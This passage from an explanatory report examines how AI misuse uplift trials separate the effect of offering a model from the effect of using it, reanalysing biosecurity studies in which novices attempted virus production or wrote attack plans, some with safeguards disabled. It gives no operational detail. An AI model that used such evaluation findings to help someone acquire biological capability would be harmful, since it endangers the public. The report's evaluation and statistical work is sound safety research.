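A *practice period* serves a similar purpose but lets people learn by doing. If everyone practises on unrelated tasks before assignment, the trial estimates the effect of the offer on people who are past the first stage of learning. Some volunteers will lose interest and leave during the practice. This does not bias the comparison, because they leave before assignment, but those who remain may be unusually patient.

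Researchers can instead *vary the training at random*. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), novices learned one of three sets of prompting guidelines, and training made their requests more organised and precise. Dropout and technical problems left the groups unequal in size, a common risk in longer experiments. To find out whether better requests lead to more uplift, a trial also needs people who get the training but no model. Suppose the success rates in such a trial were:

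| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 16% | 18% |
| Internet plus model | 25% | 31% |

Training adds 6 points for people with the model and 2 points for people without it, so 2 of the 6 points may have nothing to do with AI. Training increases the uplift from the offer by 4 points, from 9 to 13. If take-up is 60% with or without training, those 4 points must come from heavier or more skilled use, and usage logs can help show which. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing for a difference between two effects, such as this one, takes about four times as many participants as testing for one effect.

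In a *randomised encouragement* design, everyone can use the model, but only a randomly chosen group is urged to. Educational researchers used this design in 1984 to study preparation for an American graduate admissions test. It suits settings where nobody can block AI, such as an office. It estimates the effect of use among people who use the model only if encouraged, who may differ from those who would use it anyway.

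A trial that uses reminders to encourage use is also more prone to error than one with a blocked comparison group, because reminders can turn light users into heavier ones. Suppose that out of every 100 people, reminders bring in 20 new users, whose success rate rises by 5 percentage points, and make 10 existing users consult the model more, which raises their success rate by 10 points. The overall success rate rises by 2 points and take-up by 20, so dividing the first by the second gives an estimated gain of 10 points per new user, twice what the new users actually gained.

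*Required use* eliminates non-use but may produce token use instead. If the 40% who never opened the model in the graded trial had to send one message each and gained nothing from it, take-up would rise to 100% and the ratio would fall from 15 points to 9, although the model helped as much as before. A stricter rule, such as using the model on 80% of tasks, could make results worse if it made people use the model on tasks they would have done better without it. Trials that require use measure the effect of being told to use a model. That estimate is more useful to an employer who plans to make a tool compulsory than to a government worried about attackers, who will use whatever they find helpful.

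The remaining design is an *expert-operated arm*, in which someone skilled with AI runs the model on the novice's behalf. It comes closer to measuring how much the model might help a user who prompts well. But if the operator also knows the subject, her own knowledge will inflate the measured uplift. Researchers could choose operators who know AI but not the subject, and give the comparison group the same operators with only a search engine. They would also need several operators, because if one person ran the model for every novice, the result would depend heavily on that person's habits, however many novices took part.

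### Proficiency that keeps changing

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 thought that people's skill with AI keeps changing. One said that repeating a trial on the same group six months later would give a different result, partly because people would have become more familiar with language models. If the second trial also used a newer model, its result would reflect changes in both the model and its users. Researchers could separate these effects by adding an arm that uses the old model, if the developer still offers it. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee fixed versions of their models for the length of a study.

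To deal with differences in skill within a trial, practitioners proposed screening volunteers, giving introductory training, adjusting for skill in the analysis, and balancing the arms on prior experience with AI. Screening and training change whom the result applies to, while balancing the arms makes the comparison more precise without changing whom the result applies to.

One proposal for handling non-compliance is to monitor the comparison group and remove anyone who used AI, which risks the same selection bias as any per-protocol comparison. Another is an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers could use those admissions to exclude people, but it would be better to keep everyone in the analysis and count admitted use as part of the comparison group's take-up. Paying participants for success makes them try harder, as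 a real attacker would, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

One practitioner complained that people often confuse two questions. The first is how well people can do a task with AI now. The second, which often matters more for safety, is how well they would do if a developer released the model and they spent several years getting better at using it. A trial of untrained novices addresses only the first. Training, practice and expert operators bring a trial closer to the second, but they are substitutes for years of ordinary use, which no trial has observed.

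## The 2025 Active Site laboratory trial read under each definition

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in synthetic biology, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues describe the eight-week trial as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory, though it was far shorter than years of ordinary use. They published enough detail about attendance and model use for readers to calculate the effect of the offer, a per-protocol comparison and a complier effect for the same participants.

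### The design

The participants were 153 people from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of AI training. Then 76 people were randomly assigned access to the internet alone, and 77 to the internet plus frontier models from three developers, with the safety classifiers off. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total.

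The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production make up what Hong and colleagues call the core sequence, which models the essential path to producing a virus. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists judged the samples without knowing which arm they came from.

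The rules also limited how much anyone could use a model. Participants had access only during sessions, and Active Site barred both arms from studying the tasks at home. Even a keen participant could not spend evenings asking a chatbot what went wrong that day, as someone with a real project could.

The researchers specified the main estimand in advance as the difference between the arms in the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They listed discontinuation, withdrawal and protocol deviations as intercurrent events and handled them with the treatment policy strategy. They did not list never opening a model, but they excluded nobody from the main analysis for ignoring the models, so the main result is an intention-to-treat effect. For the time people took to succeed, they chose a hypothetical strategy, which in effect estimates how long success would have taken if nobody had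 left early.

### Results for everyone assigned

In the arm with the models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only arm (P = 0.759). The arm with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

| | Internet only | Internet plus models | Difference in points (95% interval) |
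|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Cell culture came closest to significance, with P = 0.059 on a one-sided test for a benefit. Hong and colleagues registered the one-sided test in advance, but a two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.1. They also did not adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each involves a distinct skill.

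Other cell culture results were also better with the models. The median time to success was 31 days with the models and 45 without, and the median number of attempts was three rather than four. These measures come from the same people doing the same task, so they are not independent confirmation, but they make it more likely that the models helped at least a little.

Hong and colleagues caution that the design limits causal conclusions about individual tasks. Participants chose what to work on, and they could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Because participants were randomly assigned, the 6.3-point difference in virus production across everyone assigned is still an unbiased, though imprecise, estimate of how much the offer of AI access changed the share of people who finished that task. It does not measure how much the models helped with virus production itself,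 because people who finished cell culture sooner had more time left for virus production.

### A null result from nine successes

The trial was big enough to detect the effect its designers expected. They assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the arm with the models would complete the core sequence. A trial with about 75 people per arm would detect a difference that large 90% of the time. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, the researchers acknowledge that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result. Two more successes in the arm with the models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

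Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From the internet-only arm's 6.6% success rate, doubling the odds would raise the rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. So if the models had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would probably not have detected the effect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12% would require more than 300 people per arm.

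The result was still informative, because many people had expected a large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The respondents predicted that 12% of the internet-only arm and 27% of the arm with the models would complete the core sequence. That 15-point gain is above the trial's confidence interval, which has an upper limit of 6.9 points.

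As a ratio, however, the forecast was a 2.25-fold increase, which lies within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore contradict the forecast in percentage points but not as a ratio. The results differ because novices in both arms did much worse than the forecasters expected, so even a large relative increase would add few percentage points. The 6.9 points are weak reassurance for someone who thinks a real attacker would start from a higher success rate than these novices.

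Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It gives a 1.32-fold increase for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), whereas the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate changed direction because the model also uses results from the other tasks, and the AI arm did better on most of them. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is a 1.42-fold increase (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The upper limits apply only to the average effect of offering AI access, so individual participants could have gained much more.

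The trial also measured partial progress. Participants offered the models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and further modelling put the probability that the offer helped people advance at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. Partial progress is still useful to measure when so few people finish, because a novice who gets most of the way in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

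### What the per-protocol set removed

Hong and colleagues also analysed a per-protocol set of 128 people, 64 from each arm. In this set, 79.7% of the arm with the models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet-only arm. The difference grew from 13.6 points to 17.2 and became statistically significant (P = 0.025).

The filter selects mostly for attendance or task success and very little for use, so this result is poor evidence that people who used the models properly gained more from them. To qualify, a participant had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeed at all five tasks before the end, and have at least one recorded interaction with what the researchers provided. One question to a model in eight weeks met the second requirement. The written definition also accepts a web search or attendance at a training event, so someone in the arm with the models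 could have qualified without opening a model.

The numbers of people behind the percentages show where the larger difference came from.

| Succeeded at cell culture | Internet only | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 |
| Per-protocol set | 40 of 64 | 51 of 64 |
| People the filter removed | 2 of 12 | 2 of 13 |

The arm with the models had 11 more successes both before and after the filter. The filter removed 25 people, of whom 21 had failed, and a difference of 11 successes is a larger percentage of 64 people than of 77. The smaller P value doesn't reflect any additional benefit from the models. It is also one-sided, and doubling it gives 0.05, the conventional threshold.

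The table shows no obvious sign of the selection that an attendance filter can introduce. Nearly equal numbers of people left the two arms, and those who left did about equally badly. Similar numbers don't prove, though, that the same kinds of people left each arm.

According to Hong and colleagues, the per-protocol set estimates the effect under "ideal adherence conditions". That is accurate only if adherence means attending sessions. At best, the 17.2 points are the effect of offering models to people who would attend nearly every session in either arm. A government worried about unusually persistent novices might want that number, but it does not measure how much heavy use of the models helps.

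Restricting the analysis to the per-protocol set made almost no difference for the core sequence. All nine people who succeeded were in that set, so the comparison became 4 of 64 against 5 of 64.

### The effect among compliers

Of the 77 people offered the models, 75 used them (sent at least one message), so take-up was 97.4%. The other two withdrew within 48 hours of the start.

Hong and colleagues did not report a complier effect, but readers can calculate one from their figures by dividing the 13.6 points for cell culture by the difference in take-up between the arms. The answer depends on how many people in the internet-only arm used AI. In the exit survey, four admitted using it, two of them once and two occasionally, and another seven did not answer.

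| Users in the internet-only arm | Difference in take-up | Complier effect on cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 points | 13.9 points |
| The 4 who admitted it | 92.1 points | 14.7 points |
| Those 4 and the 7 who gave no answer | 82.9 points | 16.4 points |

Even the estimate in the last row, which is based on the worst case for everyone who didn't answer, is less than 3 points above the effect of the offer. The confidence intervals are much wider than these differences, with the first row's running from about −2 to 29 points.

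Violations of the exclusion restriction would matter little here. There are only two never-takers for every 75 users, so the offer would have to change the never-takers' success rate by about 38 percentage points to move the estimate by one point. The effect on compliers is also close to the effect on everyone, because nearly everyone is a complier. Few trials will come this close to estimating the effect of use without strong assumptions, at least when "use" means any use at all.

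Outright non-use therefore cannot explain the null result for the core sequence. Dividing the effect of −1.4 points by 97.4% still gives −1.4 points. The upper end of the interval rises from 6.9 points to 7.1, or to 8.3 if all 11 doubtful people in the internet-only arm count as users. A critic who attributes the null result to lack of use has to argue that people used the models too little or too badly.

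Contamination is a slightly more serious possibility, since the internet-only arm had only five successes and four of its participants admitted using AI. Hong and colleagues found that excluding these four did not change any conclusions. In the most extreme case, all four would be among the five who succeeded, and removing them would leave 1 success in 72 against 4 in 77, a difference that would still arise by chance about one time in five.

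### How unevenly people used the models

The 97.4% take-up covers use ranging from near zero to 1.4 million tokens per person. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 850 prompts over the average of 37 sessions attended. That is substantial use, so most participants did not just try a model briefly and give up. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the tokens, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%.

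About 40% of the AI arm had no recorded image uploads. The true share who uploaded none is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models and so missed anyone who uploaded images only to Anthropic's Claude.

If only people who uploaded images were counted as users, the complier effect on cell culture would rise to about 23 points, which illustrates the error a strict cut-off causes.

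Hong and colleagues tested whether people who used the models more did better at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39 for tokens per session (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploaded images (0.59 to 1.52). They concluded that participants who used the models more "did not perform better". They took this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship and suggested that effective use may take more skill in prompting than participants had.

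The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. The odds ratios are for a one-standard-deviation difference in use. For someone with the arm's average success rate of 69%, an odds ratio of 1.39 corresponds to a rise to about 75%, and the ends of the interval correspond to a fall to 61% and a rise to 86%. Heavier users did somewhat better in this sample, and the data are compatible with their doing much better. The offer of AI access had an odds ratio of about 1.8 for cell culture, which is well inside the interval, so the test could have missed a relationship with use as strong as the effect the trial was run to look for.

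Even a more precise estimate would not show whether using AI helped, because people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The measure of use is also an average over whole sessions, in which participants often worked on several tasks at once. A novice who learned cell culture from a few good answers and then spent weeks asking about molecular cloning would look like a heavy user in an analysis of cell culture.

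Participants in both arms most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, yet the number of YouTube searches had no significant effect either. Its odds ratio was 1.45, almost the same as for tokens. The null result for tokens is therefore weak evidence that using the models more does not help.

Nonverbal reasoning predicted success, with an odds ratio of 1.91 across the two arms, so a fairer test of heavy use would compare people of similar ability and count only messages about the task in question. The researchers specified their other subgroup analyses before they knew who was in which arm and added the token analysis after those, so it is best read as a description of the sample. Participants may well have lacked skill with the models, but the evidence for that has to come from their questions and the responses they received.

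### What the transcripts show about molecular cloning

Active Site's designers expected the models to help most with molecular cloning, where they assumed a rise from 58.5% to 85.5%. The actual rates were 18% without the models and 16% with them. This was the trial's largest shortfall from expectations, so it needs more explanation than the small gains on other tasks.

The task has a planning stage, which a participant can do entirely at a computer, and a practical stage at the bench. Of the 77 people with the models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those were originally coded as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed. By that coding, 44 people had planned correctly and then failed in the laboratory, so the problem initially seemed to be hands-on skill.

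In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They report that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. When the team recoded all participants by their last attempt, 27 had used the wrong materials, 4 had used the right materials with the wrong method, and only 29 had an approach that could have worked.

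Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable plan but failed at the bench. Among the 29 with a workable plan, the success rate was 41%, compared with 21% for the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the rate, since the others might have failed in the laboratory even with a workable plan. People who plan well may also do more careful laboratory work.

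The transcripts suggest that the models caused many of the planning errors. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often produced wrong answers on this task, while participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. They also found that people with the models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but requested the right materials at a similar rate. Participants seem to have noticed the models' limits, since their belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth.

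In the usage logs, someone who followed a model's wrong plan still counts as a full user. That could be one reason token use was only weakly related to success, although this relationship was tested for cell culture, where the advice was better.

How to divide the blame between the models and their users is less clear. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential errors, and that the 2025 models performed much worse than the newer ones when given low-quality prompts. The second finding blurs the distinction between unskilled use and wrong advice, because a vague question that gets a wrong answer from an older model may be good enough for a newer one. Part of what looked like a lack of skill in 2025 can therefore disappear with newer models, even if users don't become more skilled.

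As a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, or about 32%. That is twice the actual rate and well above the internet-only arm's 18%. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that people who planned badly were as good at the bench as people who planned well, and that novices would recognise and follow the better advice. Testing a newer model on the old questions would show its answers but not what the participants would have done next.

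The recoding is also weak evidence about uplift unless someone recodes the internet-only arm in the same way. The effect of the models on planning is the difference between the two arms, and people who had only a search engine also made planning errors, so the 31 unworkable plans, though a large number, don't measure that effect on their own.

The reanalysis weakens a popular interpretation of the trial, that the null result proves laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice and can't be learned from text. In molecular cloning, more people failed with an unworkable plan than failed at the bench with a workable one. Active Site had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge, but it had a much higher success rate than the other core tasks and showed the clearest sign of a benefit from the models.

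### Whether the trial understates what the models could do

Hong and colleagues think two explanations for the gap between the models' high test scores and the trial's result may both be true. Written tests may overstate how useful models are to untrained novices, and their trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. They describe finding out how much each contributes as a key challenge. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools around the models.

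METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a commentary giving the personal view of one of the trial's co-authors. The co-author argues that a trial like this measures a combination of what the model can do and how well participants can use it. It may understate real-world capability because many participants may be slow to learn, and other companies may need months to build tools that get more out of a new model. But the co-author adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials tend to underestimate or overestimate capability, and that this one still suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests. The co-author also says more data would be needed to know whether uploading images helps, which 40% of participants never did.

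Whether the trial understates uplift depends on which effect it is used to estimate. It has no obvious bias as an estimate of the effect of offering mid-2025 models to briefly trained novices for 156 hours, though its margin of error is wide. It probably underestimates what the same models could do for a skilled user, and the transcripts are the best evidence of that. It is out of date as an estimate for 2026 models.

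Some features of the trial have the opposite effect. Participants had training and used models without safety classifiers, so they probably got more help than untrained users of the ordinary products would. Active Site also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, separated the project into individual tasks, and simplified some of them. A real project would be harder, so the success rates in both arms are probably higher than they would be in practice. The difference between the arms could be either too small or too large as an estimate for a real project. If a model would also help people find equipment and suppliers, the trial missed some of its benefit. But if most novices could never set up a laboratory, even with a model, the gain on a whole project would be close to zero however well the model taught cell culture.

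The METR commentary recommends running trials like this about twice a year to check whether cheaper written tests still predict what people can do. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, and a team that has already recruited participants can fairly easily add another model for them to use. But with success rates this low, the number of participants would still limit what a repeat could detect, unless newer models help people much more or the researchers choose a main outcome that more novices can reach.

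## What other trials report about access and use

In Active Site's trial, 97% of the participants offered models used them, so the effect of access and the effect of any use were almost the same. Readers can check this only because the researchers logged use and published the count. The amount recorded about use varies widely across other misuse trials, and their headline results mostly compare people with and without access.

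### Two planning trials from 2024

The first sizeable trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave the members of each group access to either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, then asked everyone questions about the stages of making a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

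OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the public version. Because the groups differed in both knowledge and model version, comparing their results does not establish that experts use a model more skilfully than students do.

In the same year, RAND published a trial that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model. It found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans (P = 0.64). When researchers assign teams rather than individuals, one member can use the model for everyone, so take-up can be 100% of teams even if most members never open the model.

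### Encouraged and logged use

The computer-based biology trial by Zhang and colleagues had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Average accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4, and the difference is 12 percentage points.

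The trial combined two designs. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds to work either with or without models, usually on one task each. The other ten, who mostly came from fields such as literature and film, alternated between the two conditions from task to task. Comparing each person's work under both conditions removes differences in talent. However, what someone learns from a model in one task may help them in the next, when they work without it. This mild contamination would make the measured effect too small.

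The researchers encouraged everyone with access to use the models, and 93.5% of them said they used the models for research. If the other 6.5% used no model and nobody in the comparison group did either, dividing 12 points by 93.5% gives an effect of use of 12.8 points. But the 93.5% includes anyone who used a model at least once. Someone who worked on many questions may have answered some without a model, so take-up per question could be lower and the effect of use per question higher.

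Participants used particular tools much less consistently. They used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, in 37.5% of the tasks for which they had it. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. The 12 points are therefore the effect of offering people a choice of models. Dividing them by 37.5%, which gives 32 points, would wrongly attribute everything the other models contributed to Deep Research.

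The results also depended on what the comparison group had. On a long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. People without models scored slightly higher (0.582) than people with them (0.534), but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the search for literature, a step where a model could have helped.

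Some of the evidence on how people used the models is rough. The researchers used language models to label what participants described in their written comments. By these labels, a model refused a request from 24.7% of participants with access, but also from 22.1% of participants without it, who should have had no model to refuse them. Some of them may have used one anyway, but more probably the labelling picked up something else. Zhang and colleagues also report that people who deferred more to the models did better. This compares people within one arm, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks they chose to defer on.

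### Supervised planning sessions

The largest misuse trial comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved a model. The model was unreleased, and Amazon added safeguards before deploying it more widely.

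The trial had three groups. Two worked only on the first day, one with the model and one without it. The third planned for six hours without the model, then came back on a second day for four hours to revise the plan with it. This let the researchers estimate "generative uplift", the benefit of having the model when starting a plan, and "revisionist uplift", the benefit of having it when improving one.

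Uplift in a field counted as material only if at least one measure of plan quality showed a statistically significant rise of at least 10% of its scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so the effect of access can depend on when people get it.

The estimate of generative uplift is an ordinary effect of access, comparing people who had the model on the first day with people who did not. The estimate of revisionist uplift is weaker because it compares people's plans before and after a second session, and nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. Four more hours of work might have improved the plans anyway, and the design cannot separate that improvement from the model's help. A fourth group that revised its plans using only the internet would have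 solved this problem.

Nearly all participants used the model. Facilitators checked on them throughout the sessions, and participants exchanged 27,766 prompts and responses with the model while writing or revising 353 plans, an average of roughly 40 prompts and 40 responses per plan. Depending on the field, 96% to 97.8% of these plans had at least one logged exchange in which the model gave technical instructions. These percentages are a lower limit on take-up because some people may have used the model without receiving such instructions.

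With take-up of at least 96%, the effect of any use is at most about 4% larger than the effect of access. If access raised a score by 10 points, use would have raised it by no more than about 10.4. Non-use therefore cannot explain a small difference between the groups, as was also the case at Active Site.

### Trials that do not report how much people used the model

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. The researchers randomly assigned five to the internet and five to the internet plus ChatGPT o1, and encouraged the second group to use its "deep research" mode. They did not report how much anyone used it.

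| | Internet only | Internet plus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Even the largest of these differences, on the first attempt, would arise by chance about half the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, and this could include help with writing a prompt. That probably reduced unskilled use in the group with the model, but staff also helped the group without it, which raised the baseline success rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy without AI for the trial to reveal much uplift.

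In an earlier version of the pilot, volunteers could talk to ChatGPT and show it the laboratory through a camera. The researchers saw that most volunteers found this distracting and went back to reading text. ChatGPT also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A log would have recorded these volunteers as active users with access to video and voice, although they made little use of either.

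Anthropic has run several small trials. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports groups of eight to ten people and lists no comparable trial from six other developers, evidently not counting OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of the results, scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4.

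Anthropic does not report how much participants used Claude, so nobody outside the company can calculate the effect of use. The contractors had good reason to use it, since they had two days to complete a hard assignment. The reported result, 2.53, is a ratio, and readers cannot simply divide it by take-up. If 80% of the group with Opus 4 used it, and the other 20% scored the same as the internet-only group, the users would have scored about 2.9 times as high as the internet-only group. With full take-up, the figure would remain 2.53.

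An earlier laboratory pilot at Anthropic in 2024 had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. All of them, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well at the basic tasks. When most people succeed without a model, neither access nor use can raise the success rate much.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete virology protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group.

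In a previous trial, people with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people with Opus 4.6. With only ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to the schedule, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. People may also have used the newer model less, or less well, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic does not report their use of it.

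Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times without a human participant. Those runs averaged 4.0 failures, close to the 4.3 average for the twelve biologists who had access to the model. If many of the biologists had barely used it, their average would probably have been much further from 4.0. This is imperfect evidence of use, because the model had extra tools in the runs without a participant, and the biologists may have fixed some of its errors while adding others.

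### Putting an AI expert on the team

More recent exercises at Anthropic build skilled use into the design. For its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using language models. Each team had to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three teams had specialist knowledge of plant diseases, and the biologists in the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams.

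Every team had the model, so this exercise measures how much specialist knowledge still matters when people have AI and expert help in using it, not the effect of access. Anthropic reports that the teams needed 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But nobody attempted the task without the model, so the time saving depends on the graders' guesses.

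Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These ratings are opinions about the effect of use, and people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

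Pairing biologists with AI experts does not remove differences in skill. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. It thinks that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of AI.

| Trial | Participants | Use of the model | What the main result compares |
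|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Encouraged and logged | Accuracy with and without access |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Supervised and logged | Plans with and without access |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Encouraged, amount not reported | Completion with and without access |
| Anthropic, weapon acquisition | 8–10 per group | Not reported | Plans with and without access |
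| Anthropic, virology protocol | 28 | Not reported | Failures with each model and with the internet only |
| Anthropic, crop disease | Six teams | AI expert on each team | Specialists and generalists, all with access |

### Optional tools at work

Employers usually give staff a tool and let them decide whether to use it, so non-use is common. Economists who run trials in companies therefore tend to estimate the effect of use as well as the effect of access.

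*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2024) combined three experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access to an AI assistant that suggests code, but 30% to 40% of the developers never tried it. The main result is a 26% increase in completed tasks among developers who used the assistant (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%). This is a complier effect, estimated using random assignment as an instrument.

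A company that bought the assistant for everyone should have expected an average gain below the 26% among users. If 65% of developers with access used it and nobody else did, the average gain across everyone offered it would be about 17%. Some developers in the comparison groups also got the assistant, which would make the difference between the groups even smaller.

The 26% figure depends on the exclusion restriction, which could fail because developers work together. If a developer's colleagues write more code with the assistant, he may have more of their code to review and less time for his own, even if he never uses the assistant himself. The figure also may not apply to the people who didn't use the assistant. Less experienced developers were more likely both to adopt it and to gain from it, so the remaining non-users might well gain less than 26% if their employer made them use it.

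*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a six-month trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Randomly chosen workers got an assistant built into the email, meeting and writing software they already used. About 80% of them used it, and in the second half of the trial these users spent two fewer hours a week on email. Averaged over everyone offered the assistant, that is about 1.6 hours a week.

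The two-hour estimate for users is also uncertain. Workers in both groups worked at the same companies and emailed one another, so the assistant could have changed how much email the comparison group received. Some workers without the assistant may also have pasted their emails into a public chatbot. If they did so without the researchers observing it, the true effect of use would be larger than two hours.

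### AI in teaching

Trials in education show why dividing by take-up can mislead. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers. Students offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 standard deviations higher on English alone.

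Some students missed sessions, so the effect of attending was larger than the effect of the offer. But the students in the programme got extra lessons, time at a computer and a teacher's attention as well as the chatbot, while the comparison group got no programme. Dividing the gain by attendance would therefore estimate the effect of the whole package, not the effect of using AI. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the researchers would have needed a third group that attended the same sessions without it.

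*Tutor CoPilot: A Human-AI Approach for Scaling Real-Time Expertise* (Wang et al., 2024) reports a trial that gave randomly chosen online tutors a tool that suggests what to say to a struggling student. The researchers measured the results of the students, not the tutors. The trial included about 900 tutors and 1,800 schoolchildren. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lower-rated tutors.

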